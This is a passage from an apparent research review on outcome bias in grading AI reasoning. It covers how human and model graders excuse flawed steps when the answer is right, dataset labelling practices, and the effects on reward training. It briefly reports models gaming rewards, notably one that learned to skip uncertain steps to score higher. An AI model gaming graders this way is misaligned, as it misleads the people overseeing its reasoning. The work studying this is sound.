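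Graders were better at finding the first error when given the answer, even after a correction for lucky guesses. They also flagged a step after the true first error more often (in 34.7% of flawed traces, up from 20.9%), as would be expected if they worked backwards from the answer. Most of the flawed traces had wrong answers, so these averages mainly describe traces whose answers showed that there was an error.

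### Revealing the answer after a blind verdict

Graders gave a blind verdict and then saw the certified answer. Of the traces they had passed blind, they then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with right answers.

Yeadon and colleagues found that revealing the answer also led model graders to withdraw earlier flags. Compared with the control condition, the withdrawal rate rose by 41.4 points on sound traces, where the flags were mistaken, and by 18.9 points on flawed traces with right answers, where the flags were correct. Among graders with enough cases to compare, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at withdrawing only the mistaken flags. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B withdrew flags about equally often whether or not the trace contained an error.

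As with people, the reasoning can also change a model grader's judgment of the answer. Tu and colleagues tested this by asking models whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning that had produced them. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers alone and 88.0% with the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when the reasoning was included, 18.8% compared with 43.0%.

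### Certifying a wrong answer

Traces with right and wrong answers differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept the trace fixed and changed the certified answer. This is the best available test of how a grader's belief about the answer affects its judgment of the steps. They used seven of the eight models for this test.

The first experiment used 82 flawed traces with wrong answers and falsely certified each answer as correct. Graders flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they were blind. Among the strongest graders, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the traces when blind and 19.2% with the false certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 84.1% to 26.8%.

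In 177 cases, a blind grader had already identified the exact step containing the error. The grader passed the trace in only 2 of these cases when the true answer was certified, but in 98 when the certificate was false.

Yeadon and colleagues then did the reverse with 50 sound traces. They took a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question and presented it to the grader as correct. Flagging rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader marked a step in the middle of the trace as wrong rather than the conclusion. A wrong reference answer can therefore produce a false step label on correct work. This could easily happen in practice, because some of the benchmark's official answers were wrong.

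*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when the reference answer conflicted with model graders' existing knowledge, they tended to ignore it. The physics questions were difficult enough that the graders often had no firm answer of their own, so a false certificate might have less effect on easier problems. However, the strongest physics graders, which presumably could solve more of the questions, changed their verdicts as much as most of the others.

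### Whether the graders were being unreasonable

Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a trusted answer isn't necessarily irrational, because a reliable certificate is evidence about a trace. In their data, all 130 sound traces reached the right answer, compared with 24 of the 107 flawed ones (22%). By the formula given earlier, a right answer multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by about 4.5. A grader that was 80% sure of an error should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the trace is sound from 20% to 53% on learning that the answer is right, and would be justified in passing it.

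A wrong answer is even stronger evidence, because every trace in the collection that had one contained an error. A grader that accepted the false certificate was therefore justified in concluding that a sound trace must contain an error somewhere. Its mistake was marking a correct step as the error.

The 98 abandoned diagnoses are harder to justify, at least where the grader had confirmed that the step was false. Some graders may have named a step without confirming that it was false, and dropping the diagnosis could be reasonable in those cases. Yeadon and colleagues asked for a confidence score with each verdict, so one could test whether graders abandoned high-confidence diagnoses as readily as low-confidence ones.

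Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed eight models a text along with a low score that supposedly came from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had picked the score at random, so it had no value as evidence, but seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without it. The researchers also warned one model, on one task, to disregard the earlier score, and this did not reduce the overall effect. The models could not have known that the score was random, though, so they too may have treated it as evidence.

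### How far the physics results can be trusted

The result for flawed traces with right answers rests on only 24 traces, and most of their errors did not affect the conclusion. Eight had errors in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or later corrected, seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic errors that left the requested result unchanged. A grader that passed such a trace might have detected the error but judged it unimportant, even though the instructions were to report the first false step.

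Only two traces reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude goes down, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The answer was right because the frequency also goes down. Traces like these matter most for training, but two are far too few to measure how graders treat them.

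The people and models who labeled the traces as sound or flawed also knew the reference answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in traces with right answers and labeled some flawed traces as sound. The lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24 flawed traces. These problems matter much less for the test that presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, because it compares verdicts on identical traces and depends mainly on knowing that the answers were wrong.

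### The gaps for people and for models

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people's flaw-detection rate was 5.8 percentage points lower when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. The gap was at least 14 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 72 for o1. Some of this contrast arises because people graded only solutions to grade-school problems, while the models also graded solutions to competition problems, on which they did worse.

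People were also stricter than the models. They marked down 17% of the sound solutions, whereas the models marked down between 3% and 10%. By the signal detection formulas, people had a sensitivity of 1.62 and a threshold of −0.15 on solutions with right answers. If GPT-5's pass rate for sound solutions was within the range of the nine models, its sensitivity was between 1.35 and 1.87 and its threshold between −0.89 and −0.64. GPT-5 may therefore have told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as people did, and missed more flaws because it passed more solutions of both kinds. Claude Fable 5 had a sensitivity of at least 2.28, clearly higher than that of the human participants, while o1 had at most 1.16.

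Park and colleagues also tested people and six models on images and moral arguments. People reported an error in 39% of arguments with an omitted step, and the models did so in 30% to 68%. For contradictions, the figures were 69% for people and 70% to 94% for models. The models' performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They detected 31% of omitted steps when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error, with the same rate of false alarms. Any single estimate of how much worse models are than people therefore depends partly on the prompt.

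Newer models do well on an easier version of the task. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models of the same type as Jev, all from autumn 2026. The models compared two responses to a question, both with the right answer, and the researchers then made the reasoning in the better one faulty. For example, the altered response might argue that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The probability that a typical model gave to the altered response fell by 0.83.

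In Sun and colleagues' study, Jev graded solutions one at a time and caught at most 67.8% of the flaws in those with correct answers. The flaws in the two studies differ, and an absurd reason is easier to notice than a missing step. The pairwise task also discourages relying on the final answer, because when both responses are correct, the grader has to choose between them on some other basis.

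## What the records of labelled reasoning datasets show

Several research groups have published collections of model reasoning graded by people. Their records show how raters treat traces with right and wrong answers in ordinary work, and how the answer can affect the labels through the researchers' choices even if no rater is biased. None of the groups set out to study outcome bias, and none compared raters who knew the answer with raters who did not.

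Three of these projects go beyond the mathematics and physics problems described earlier. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) presents BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset for which people looked for the first error in reasoning about simple puzzles. For *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people did the same with science and logic questions. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), people judged how well AI agents carried out tasks on websites.

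The table gives some agreement figures as κ or α. Both correct for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Project | What raters had | Traces | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training labels | Worked solution | 1,560, on problems the model usually got wrong | 92% on the first error (κ = 0.915) |
| Uesato and colleagues, test labels | Worked solution | 200 with right answers from each of ten models | 87% on whether the trace was sound (κ = 0.34) |
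| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | Final answer | About 75,000, of which 14% had right answers | At least 75% with researchers' labels, in order to qualify |
| Tyen and colleagues, BIG-Bench Mistake | Guidelines | 1,200 graded by people, of which 15% had right answers | α = 0.979 to 0.998 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ProcessBench | Worked solution | Mathematics, from grade school to olympiad level | All three experts agreed on 48% to 67% of flawed traces, depending on difficulty |
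| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, LSR-Ben | Access to answers not stated | 3,595, about half of them flawed | All three raters agreed on 72% to 92%, after exchanging reasons |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Reference answer | 18 in physics | 93% on the answer, 86% on whether there was an error, 43% on the step |
| Rosset and colleagues | Task and unscored rubric | 106 web tasks | κ = 0.57 on outcome, 0.45 on process |

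### Disagreement over traces with right answers

Uesato and colleagues accepted only raters who found the first mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21, who disagreed with other raters too often. The remaining raters agreed well on the training traces, which had a mixture of right and wrong answers. The 92% agreement figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers calculated it on the same traces they had used to decide whose work to discard.

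To test their models, Uesato and colleagues collected separate labels for traces with right answers only, and κ fell to 0.34. They suggest that a trace with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be more subtle. This is plausible, but the earlier κ measures agreement on which step contained the first error, while the 0.34 measures agreement on whether the trace had any error. Raters also passed about nine in ten of the test traces, so they would often have agreed by chance, which lowers κ. Raw agreement fell by only five percentage points.

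This disagreement makes it hard to say how many right answers came from flawed reasoning. For one model, both raters found an error in 1 of 200 traces (0.5%), and only one rater found an error in another 12, so at least one rater found an error in 6.5% of traces. For the model with the lowest average error rate, 3.4%, the two raters never marked the same trace.

The true share of flawed traces could exceed even the higher figure, because both raters can miss the same error. Averaged over the ten models, a single rater marked 8.0% of traces as flawed, and both raters marked 2.4%. If every mark was justified and the raters missed errors independently, each rater caught about 30% of the flawed traces (2.4 ÷ 8.0), and the true share was about 27%. If the marks made by only one rater were all mistakes, the true share could be as low as 2.4%.

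Some of the marks were mistakes. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen traces that raters had marked as flawed, and thought one was correct. The rater had objected to a blank step before the final answer. Another of the five had a real error that a quick reader might miss. It concluded that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gave the correct final answer of 16.

These labels can't show whether the right answers influenced the raters. Every test trace had a right answer and every rater had a worked solution, so there is no comparison group.

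Yeadon and colleagues' annotators had similar trouble agreeing about physics reasoning. In the pilot, they disagreed most over exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Agreement on which step contained the first error was 43%, or 64% when labels one step apart counted as agreement. The annotators also rated how coherent each trace was, but 92% of these ratings were the same, so the researchers dropped the question.

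The main study compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models. The two sources agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the traces that both had covered. The lead author decided the final labels for 67% of the flawed traces with right answers, whose labels matter most for measuring outcome bias, but for only 12% of the other traces.

Under the labelling rules, annotators also did not count an omitted derivation, a common flaw, as an error unless the trace later included a false statement. They could therefore label reasoning as sound when it reached a right answer through a serious gap, which is flawed by the definition used here.

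### Known answers and selected traces in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues gave raters the final answers to the problems but withheld the worked solutions, to avoid biasing raters towards one method. Uesato and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they at first asked raters to correct each faulty step. Some of the corrections stayed too close to the worked solution, even when the model had been following a different but valid method.

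Lightman and colleagues provided the final answers because these could help raters "resolve their own misunderstandings". A rater who misreads a problem may mark good steps as wrong, and seeing the answer can prompt them to recheck. But if a rater changes a verdict after checking the answer, nobody can tell from the label whether they noticed their own mistake or simply deferred to the answer.

The instructions for the main phase offered some protection against deference. Raters were supposed to give the top rating only to steps they could verify within about 30 seconds, and to mark a step as bad if checking it would take pencil and paper. Knowing the final answer does not make an unexplained leap quicker to verify, so a rater who followed this rule would mark the leap down whether or not the answer was right.

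The researchers deliberately chose mostly traces with wrong answers. In the main phase, they selected the wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated most highly, since they knew it had scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer. These were included because the researchers added them by hand or the automatic answer checker made a mistake.

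This selection could have affected the labels in two ways. Raters who find an error in most traces will come to expect one, so these raters may have been stricter than people who grade an ordinary mixture. The traces with right answers were also unusual, so if raters treated them differently, the reason could be how the researchers chose them.

Raters had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions to qualify for the main phase, and Lightman and colleagues mixed in further checks as the work went on. These checks are more likely to catch carelessness than a habit of trusting right answers, because most of the traces had wrong answers and the researchers who wrote the checks may have had the same habit.

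### Puzzles with clear mistakes

Tyen and colleagues chose tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous and raters would need no expertise. For four of the five tasks, at least three people read each trace and stopped at the first error. Of the 300 traces per task, the researchers selected 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, to avoid paying people to read long runs of correct steps.

One labelled trace reaches the right answer despite a flawed step. The model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. In its fourth step, it left out "hypochlorite" when combining the partial lists, but its final answer included the word in the correct place. The label marks the fourth step as the error.

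In the logical deduction task, raters marked 294 of the 300 traces as flawed. Only 255 traces had wrong answers, so at least 39 of the 45 with right answers were also marked as flawed. The same subtraction gives at least 11 of 45 for word sorting and 5 of 45 for tracking shuffled objects. Logical deduction questions are multiple choice, which probably explains why so much faulty reasoning ended in the right answer.

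A right answer did not stop these raters from reporting errors. In logical deduction, they passed at most 6 of the 45 traces with right answers, so they missed no more than 6 flawed ones. The answer might influence raters much more when errors are harder to recognise, as in research-level physics. The near-perfect agreement in BIG-Bench Mistake and the κ of 0.34 for mathematics solutions suggest that the difficulty of judging the steps matters a great deal.

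The arithmetic task shows the opposite pattern. Raters marked only 238 traces as flawed, although 255 had wrong answers, so at least 17 traces had a wrong answer but no error that the raters recognised. Either the raters missed a mistake, or the steps were sound and the error came at the end. Tyen and colleagues kept these traces, which is unusual.

### How filtering ties labels to outcomes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues had three raters label each trace and give reasons. If the raters disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or argue against them, for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded a trace if all three raters still disagreed. They also discarded any trace that the raters had judged correct but whose final answer was wrong. Together, these rules removed about 15% of the traces, but the researchers do not say how many each removed.

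Zheng and colleagues applied the same filter to ProcessBench, where it affected fewer than 1% of cases. Uesato and colleagues did not need a filter because they counted a wrong final answer as a faulty step. The PRM800K records list four reasons a rater might stop labelling a solution: finding an error, reaching the correct answer, reporting a faulty problem or giving up. None of these covers a solution whose steps are all correct but whose final answer is wrong.

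Filtering mathematics labels this way makes sense because a wrong answer nearly always means that a step was wrong, so if raters passed the trace, they probably missed something. But the filter removes raters' mistakes only when the answer is wrong. If raters pass a flawed trace with a right answer, it stays in the dataset as an example of sound reasoning.

This filter can make unbiased raters look biased. Suppose a collection has 400 sound traces with right answers, 100 flawed traces with right answers, and 500 flawed traces with wrong answers. The raters pass every sound trace and miss 20% of the flawed ones, whether the answer is right or wrong. They miss 20 flawed traces with right answers and 100 with wrong answers. The filter deletes the 100 and keeps the 20. Anyone who rechecked the published dataset would find that raters had missed 20% of the flawed traces with right answers and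 none of those with wrong answers. This would look like a strong outcome effect, although the answers did not influence the raters.

Filtering also helps any model grader that relies on the final answer. After filtering, every trace with a wrong answer contains an error, so a grader that flags all of these traces is always right to do so, though it still has to find the faulty step.

The filter may do more damage outside mathematics. In *The Riddle Riddle*, models fairly often reasoned correctly about a riddle and then gave a wrong answer. The same could happen with the analogies and logic questions in LSR-Ben, so the filter may have deleted some correctly labelled traces. Researchers would need those traces to test whether a wrong answer makes raters too harsh.

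In LSR-Ben, raters agreed more often on traces that ended up labelled "correct". In physics, all three raters agreed on 93.4% of these traces and 79.9% of the flawed ones. In abductive reasoning (working back from an observation to its cause), the figures were 91.1% and 71.0%. Because of the filter, every trace labelled correct also has a right answer, which might explain the higher agreement.

A simpler explanation is that raters can agree on an error-free trace in only one way, but to agree on a flawed trace they have to pick the same step out of an average of nearly 14. Agreement is also a poor test for bias, because three raters who all trust a right answer will agree perfectly.

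### Judging process and outcome on web tasks

The quality of an agent's work is easier to separate from its result in website tasks than in mathematics. An agent can do everything properly and still fail because a product is out of stock or a site requires a login. Rosset and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge how well the agent had worked and, separately, whether the user had got what they wanted.

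Two raters judged each of the 106 tasks. They agreed more about the outcome (κ = 0.57) than about whether the process was good (κ = 0.45). The raters also scored the process against a rubric, and agreement was lower still (κ = 0.36) when the researchers counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success. Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective. However, the difference is not large, since the raters disagreed about the outcome of 22 tasks and the process of 29.

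Raters who are unsure about the process might use the outcome as a guide. These figures cannot show whether they did, because agents that work well also succeed more often. Raters' opinions of the process could also affect how they judge the outcome, if a rater who admires the agent's work is slow to notice that it failed.

After giving their own verdicts, raters saw an automatic verifier's verdict and reasons. They then changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. One rater said the reviews had made them more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". But raters saw the verdict and reasons together, and no control group reconsidered without them. Some raters may have noticed a real failure they had missed, while others may have deferred to the verifier.

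### Clinicians' reviews of model rationales

Clinicians who check a model's diagnosis can also grade its rationale. If they approve rationales more often when the diagnosis is right, that alone does not show outcome bias, because those rationales are probably better, just as reasoning traces with right answers are better on average.

Adjusting for quality is difficult in medicine. Experts would have to grade each rationale without knowing the diagnosis, but a rationale usually argues for a particular disease, and an expert will have an opinion about whether that disease is likely. Difficult cases are also a problem because they lead to more wrong diagnoses and leave clinicians less certain about what counts as good reasoning.

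Medicine naturally produces cases in which sound reasoning leads to a wrong conclusion. The evidence at the first visit may point to one disease, and a later scan or biopsy may reveal another. In Spitzer and colleagues' study of radiologists, the model gave correct explanations for some of its wrong diagnoses. Researchers could have clinicians grade rationales from cases like these and tell only a random half of the clinicians what the later test showed. As in Baron and Hershey's experiments, the later result would be something the model could not have known.

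### Public data that researchers could reanalyse

PRM800K is the largest of these datasets. *Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) reproduces part of one record, which includes the correct answer, an anonymous code for the rater, the time of the rating, and whether the question was a quality check. The full dataset also records how long each solution took to label. Researchers could use the rater codes to adjust for strict and lenient raters, and the labelling times to test whether people spend less time on traces with right answers.

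A more convincing test would compare traces that begin with the same steps. PRM800K has about six solutions per problem, and some presumably share their first few steps word for word before one reaches a right answer and another a wrong one. The shared steps are equally good in both traces, so if raters found more errors in them when the trace ended in a wrong answer, the ending would be the likely reason. The test works only if raters could see how the trace ended before they judged its early steps. Many shared openings will also be too simple for anyone to get wrong, so researchers would need many pairs.

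BIG-Bench Mistake has far fewer traces, but programs could check many of the steps in its arithmetic and word-sorting tasks. Tyen and colleagues used a program instead of human raters for their fifth task, which involves closing brackets in the right order. The program found mistakes in at least 146 of 482 traces with right answers. A program that doesn't use the final answer cannot have outcome bias, though this one may have counted some harmless deviations from the expected format as mistakes.

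Researchers could run similar checks on the tasks that people labelled, then compare how many real errors the raters missed when the answer was right and when it was wrong. The checks would also show whether the 17 or more arithmetic traces with wrong answers and no marked error were sound. Each task has only 45 traces with right answers, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

In the 22 web tasks where two raters disagreed about the outcome, researchers could check whether the rater who thought the agent had succeeded also scored its process higher. Both raters saw the same recording, so differences between agents could not explain a gap in their process scores. However, a generous rater might score everything higher, and a rater who noticed a mistake might mark down both the outcome and the process. The physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues is too small for this comparison,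 since raters disagreed about the final answer in only 3 of its 18 traces.

Some grading projects may have an accidental comparison group in the problems that judges grade without a reference solution. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for graders of mathematics solutions, says that judges see a reference solution "if possible" and warns that it may contain mistakes. Comparing grades for problems with and without a reference solution could show whether having one changes how judges treat right answers. However, the two groups of problems probably differ, because solutions are easier to find for well-known competitions than for obscure ones. A fair comparison would need problems of similar difficulty from the same source, some of which happened to lack a reference solution.

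## What biased ratings do to a trained model

If raters tend to excuse flawed traces with right answers, reward models trained on their ratings can carry that bias into models whose work the raters never graded. The size of the effect depends on how common such traces are and how the developer combines the ratings with an answer check.

### From the rater to the model

The people studied by Sun and colleagues gave full marks to about a quarter of the flawed solutions that had right answers. If the raters who label training data behave the same way, some of their labels will mark false or unsupported steps as correct, mostly in traces with right answers. A reward model trained on these labels can predict them more accurately by using signs of a right answer, such as a plausible final number. It will then tend to score a flawed trace higher when the answer looks right.

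The developer then uses these scores to reward a model for its reasoning. If the reward also includes a check of the final answer, the model gets credit for a right answer twice, from the check and from the inflated score.

### Paying twice for a right answer

Suppose a trace earns 1 point for a right answer, plus a process rating. Unbiased raters give 1 for sound reasoning and 0 for flawed reasoning, while biased raters add 0.3 to that rating whenever the answer is right. The table compares two policies, or ways the model could end up behaving.

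| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90% | 80% |
| Sound traces | 50% | 60% |
| Average reward with unbiased ratings | 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 | 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 |
| Average reward with biased ratings | 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.67 | 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.24 = 1.64 |

With unbiased ratings, training has no reason to prefer either policy. With biased ratings it favours A, which reasons soundly less often.

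This example assumes that the developer gives both parts of the reward equal weight, that the reward model reproduces the ratings exactly, and that a right answer adds the same 0.3 to sound and flawed traces. The policies would tie without the bias, so even a tiny bias would determine which one scores higher. When A is 10 percentage points more accurate, this bias changes which policy scores higher only if B is between 10 and 13 points sounder.

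The equal bonus is the least realistic assumption, because a sound trace should already get full marks. Suppose instead that raters pass every sound trace, fail every flawed trace with a wrong answer, and pass 30% of flawed traces with right answers. If sound traces always reach the right answer, 40% of A's traces have flawed reasoning but right answers, compared with 20% of B's. A then earns 1.52 and B earns 1.46. This gap is twice as large as under the equal bonus, and the bias changes the winner whenever B's share of sound traces is between 10 and about 19 percentage points higher than A's.

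Multiplying the two parts of the reward instead of adding them gives some protection against the bias. A wrong answer then gets zero reward, and a right answer gets only its process rating. With the same biased raters, A gets 0.62 and B gets 0.66, so B still scores higher, but the bias has cut its lead from 0.10 to 0.04.

The bias also matters when every trace has the right answer. In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several traces for the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer is right, all the traces get the same score from the answer check, so only the process rating can distinguish them. If raters would pass a flawed trace, training then reinforces it as strongly as a sound one.

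### Why rewarding answers can still improve reasoning

Even a reward based only on the final answer can make sound reasoning more common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a simplified version of GRPO. The method gives each trace an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average advantages are:

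sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed traces: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

Here p is the share of traces that are sound, α is the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β is the chance that a flawed trace does, and σ is the standard deviation. Sound traces have a positive average advantage whenever α is larger than β.

In the invented collection of 1,000 traces used earlier, p is 0.7, α is 0.95 and β is 0.25. The average advantage is +0.48 for sound traces and −1.12 for flawed ones, so training pushes the model towards sound reasoning. By the same logic, biased process ratings can still improve a model's reasoning, as long as sound traces receive higher ratings on average than flawed ones.

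Despite these averages, each of the 75 flawed traces with right answers has an advantage of +0.59, the same as a sound trace with a right answer. The theorem also treats all flawed reasoning as one category. In this collection, a shortcut that reached the right answer 90% of the time would have an average advantage of +0.36, so training would reinforce it even while making other kinds of flawed reasoning rarer.

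Wen and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion parameters before and after training on final answers. They gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted a success only if an attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts. Another model graded the reasoning, and model graders often miss flaws when the answer is right, but the researchers confirmed this grader's reliability with manual checks.

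### Rewarding answers compared with rewarding steps

In the classic comparison, Uesato and colleagues (2022) rewarded one model directly for its answers and another for its steps. For their main results, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and a reward model helped choose one. Among the chosen solutions with right answers, raters found reasoning errors in 12.4% of those from the model rewarded for answers and 3.8% of those from the model rewarded for steps.

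Uesato and colleagues describe a 12.4% error rate as the best result under direct answer reward, but that model had seen only five worked examples before its training. The model rewarded for its steps, which had a 3.8% error rate, had first learned to imitate thousands of human-written solutions. When a model with that preparation received direct answer reward, its error rate was 3.7%. Much of the difference between 12.4% and 3.8% may therefore come from the preparation rather than the reward. Both rates are also uncertain. Depending on how one counts raters' disagreements, the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% from 0.5% to 7.1%.

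Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. More surprisingly, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the model that had seen only five examples, instead of rewarding its answers directly, the rate of reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

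This reward model learned a good deal about the steps even though its labels were based only on the final answer, which is the most extreme outcome effect possible. A mild bias in human labels might therefore do less harm than the double-payment example suggests. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing, however, because false steps in their mathematics problems seldom led to right answers. Where false steps often lead to right answers, checking the steps does less to help a reward model predict the labels.

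### Step labels made from final answers

Automatic step labels also come from final answers. To label the step 6 × 8 = 46 in the problem about the rolls, a program cuts the trace off after that step and has a model finish it several times. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes eight continuations, and the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer.

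The label therefore measures whether the model can still solve the problem, not whether the step is true. If the model corrects the mistake and solves the problem in 10% of continuations, the false step has a 57% chance of getting a good label (1 − 0.9⁸). If a problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations from a correct step succeed, that step has a 43% chance of getting a bad label. Requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed would catch more false steps but reject more correct ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that doing so made their reward models worse.

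One study used two tests to compare reward models trained on three kinds of labels. The first, ProcessBench, gives a score that combines how often a reward model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. In the second, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers when picking from eight |
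|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best results for finding errors and the worst for picking right answers, though the differences in the last column are small. Choosing the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that picking from eight solutions makes a weak reward model look good, because a flawed solution with a right answer still counts as correct. A developer who judges reward models only by this test could select the ones that give the most weight to final answers.

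The difference is largest for flawed solutions with right answers. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels identified the error in 1.2% of these solutions, compared with 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Both started from the same model, but their training problems and solutions differed. The PRM800K raters knew the final answers, but their labels still reflected more than whether the final answer was correct.

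Zhang and colleagues also found that four public reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence when developers multiply the step scores. These models' scores for whole solutions may therefore have depended largely on the answers, although some of the low scores could reflect real mistakes in the last step.

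Some projects build an outcome effect into their labelling rules. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), a step that a model judge rates "neutral" counts as correct if the final answer is right and as incorrect if the answer is wrong, so two identical steps can get opposite labels. The human labellers in *PSPO* (2024) had the correct answers for reference and were told to give the top label only to steps that also helped to reach the correct answer.

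Reward models can be too generous for reasons other than biased labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are labelled correct. A reward model could learn this leniency even if every label were accurate.

### Taking away the reward for flawed traces

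The closest evidence on how rewarding flawed traces affects a model comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*. They trained one model with rewards only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

They then used a small model during training to find flawed traces with right answers. A sound trace with a right answer received a reward of 1, a flawed trace with a right answer received 0, and any trace with a wrong answer received −1. The table compares models with 32 billion parameters trained with and without this penalty on two competition mathematics tests (AIME) and a multiple-choice science test (GPQA-Diamond).

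| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, without the penalty | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Right answers, with the penalty | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Flawed share of right answers, without the penalty | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share of right answers, with the penalty | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |

The penalty improved the answers as well as the reasoning. The drop in flawed reasoning may be overstated, because the model that measured it had also labeled the grader's training data. People checked 60 correct answers from each model, 20 per test, and found flawed reasoning in 15 without the penalty and 9 with it. This also suggests a drop, but the difference could be due to chance.

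Ding and colleagues also varied the penalty for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Using their formula to work out the reward for a flawed trace with a right answer gives these results:

| Reward for a flawed trace with a right answer | Test score |
|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 32.1 |
| ⅓ | 34.6 |
| 0 | 36.8 |
| −⅓ | 39.6 |

A rater who passes a third of these traces gives them the same average reward as the second row. That leniency would mean a loss of about 2 points compared with a rater who catches them all. This estimate is rough because raters miss some kinds of flaw much more often than others, and a model could learn to produce those.

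Another experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how this might happen. When they rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error, it learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest. Human raters overlook missing steps more than any other flaw, so training on their ratings could also lead a model to skip steps.

Ding and colleagues suggest, however, that flawed traces help a weak model reach its first right answers, and hold it back once it can solve the problems properly. In a preliminary test, they treated flawed traces the same as wrong answers from the start of training. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up ahead.

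### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

Developers often train a reward model only to match human verdicts on which of two responses is better, so it can succeed without learning the reasons for those verdicts. If people tend to prefer the response with the right answer, the model could take the shortcut of checking only the answer.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often models share people's reasons for their preferences. They took human preferences with written explanations, split each explanation into separate points, and had models list their own reasons before giving a verdict. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that also appear in the model's list. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human point, so a vague reason can't earn credit for several.

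The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one comparison of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters, both models preferred the same response as the human experts. The o3 model found three of the experts' four reasons, including that a response broke the length limit, while o3-mini found none and praised the emoji. A model with a low score may still have good reasons, since it may have noticed something valid that people left out.

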